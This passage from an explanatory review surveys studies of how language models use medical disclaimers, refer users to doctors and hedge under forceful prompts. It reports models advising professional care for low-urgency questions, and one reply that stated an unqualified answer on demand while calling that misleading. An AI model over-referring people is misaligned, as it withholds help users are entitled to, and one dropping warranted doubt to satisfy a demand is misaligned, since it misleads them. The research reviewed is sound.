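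Even when disclaimers were common, they were poorly matched to risk. GPT-3.5 Turbo included them in 80.7% of its answers about mental health but only 0.3% of its answers about drug safety and interactions, where a wrong detail can be dangerous. Across all models and years, drug questions had the lowest disclaimer rate, at 2.5%.

"I'm not a doctor" is true of every answer an assistant gives, so removing that disclaimer doesn't necessarily remove a useful hedge. *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies* tested whether disclaimers accompanied dangerous advice on ten invented eye emergencies. For DeepSeek R1, the share of answers with a disclaimer had almost no correlation with the share that were potentially harmful.

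Sharma and colleagues found that models with more accurate diagnoses gave fewer disclaimers on images, and they regard this as a safety concern. It could also be desirable, since a more reliable model needs fewer warnings. The correlation doesn't show which interpretation is right, because newer models tend to be more accurate and may give fewer disclaimers for unrelated reasons.

Their count also left out advice to consult a doctor, which remained very common. In *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026) gave 227 real patient questions to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 3 and DeepSeek V3 in July 2025. Of the 908 replies, 97% included advice to consult a professional. All four models gave stronger advice for more urgent cases.

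Some of that advice was probably excessive. A doctor and a psychologist had judged 77 of the questions low-urgency, meaning online advice was enough to begin with. Even for these, GPT-4o, Claude and Grok most often advised seeing a professional whether or not the symptoms persisted. GPT-4o graded the replies, and its agreement with doctors ranged from moderate to substantial, so the exact proportions are uncertain. Still, models of the same generation could omit nearly every disclaimer about being an AI while still sending too many people to the doctor.

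Other studies found that explicit disclaimers hadn't vanished either. In *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models*, GPT-4o gave them in 96.9% of its replies about children's hip X-rays, though Sharma and colleagues had found almost none in its later versions. *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models* found health disclaimers in 82.8% of text answers about low back pain but only 28% of answers about images. ChatGPT 5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Grok 4 gave none with the images. Differences in wording and definitions could explain much of the conflict between studies, but they less easily explain the sharp drop within the low back pain study, where the same models had given disclaimers in most of their text answers.

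Models can stop adding caveats to answers about drugs and medical scans, where people may most need a reminder to check. None of these studies tested whether this harmed patients, so the evidence supports only a limited warning about cutting caveats.

### Demanding a straight answer

Users can also remove hedges. *Demands Are All You Need* (2026), a high-school student's first paper, tested how the phrasing of a request affects hedging. It used 50 factual questions, such as who wrote *Hamlet*, and 50 questions of opinion, such as whether remote work is better than office work. GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each answered every question in three versions, giving 900 replies. One version invited caveats, one contained only the question, and one demanded a straight answer with "no maybes, no qualifiers". GPT-4o-mini then scored the hedging in each reply from 0 (none) to 4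 (excessive).

| Version | Factual questions | Questions of opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Invites caveats | 0.81 | 2.38 |
| Question only | 0.07 | 1.59 |
| Demands a straight answer | 0.00 | 0.43 |

Claude hedged the most when the prompt invited caveats, averaging 1.99, but all three models scored between 0.13 and 0.26 with the forceful prompt. In a sample of 100 replies, a human rater matched GPT-4o-mini's score exactly on 67% and came within one point on 92%. The effect is far too large for grading errors to explain, but it is unsurprising, since one prompt asked for caveats and another forbade them.

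The experiment gives little reason to think that the forceful prompt removed unwarranted doubt. There was hardly any to remove on easy facts, where the models scored only 0.07 when given only the question. Questions of opinion have no answer key to show that a hedge is unwarranted. The student measured style and didn't check whether the answers were correct.

One reply suggests that the prompt changed only what the model expressed. Asked whether it is ethical to eat meat, Claude answered "No", as the prompt demanded, but added that it had removed the qualifiers because the user had asked it to, and that doing so "was misleading". This was the only such reply among the 900, so it serves only as an illustration.

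When Kalai and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to guess if unsure, it answered more questions, but most of the extra answers were wrong. A user who demands a straight answer to a hard factual question takes the same risk, because demanding one gives the model no new information about the fact.
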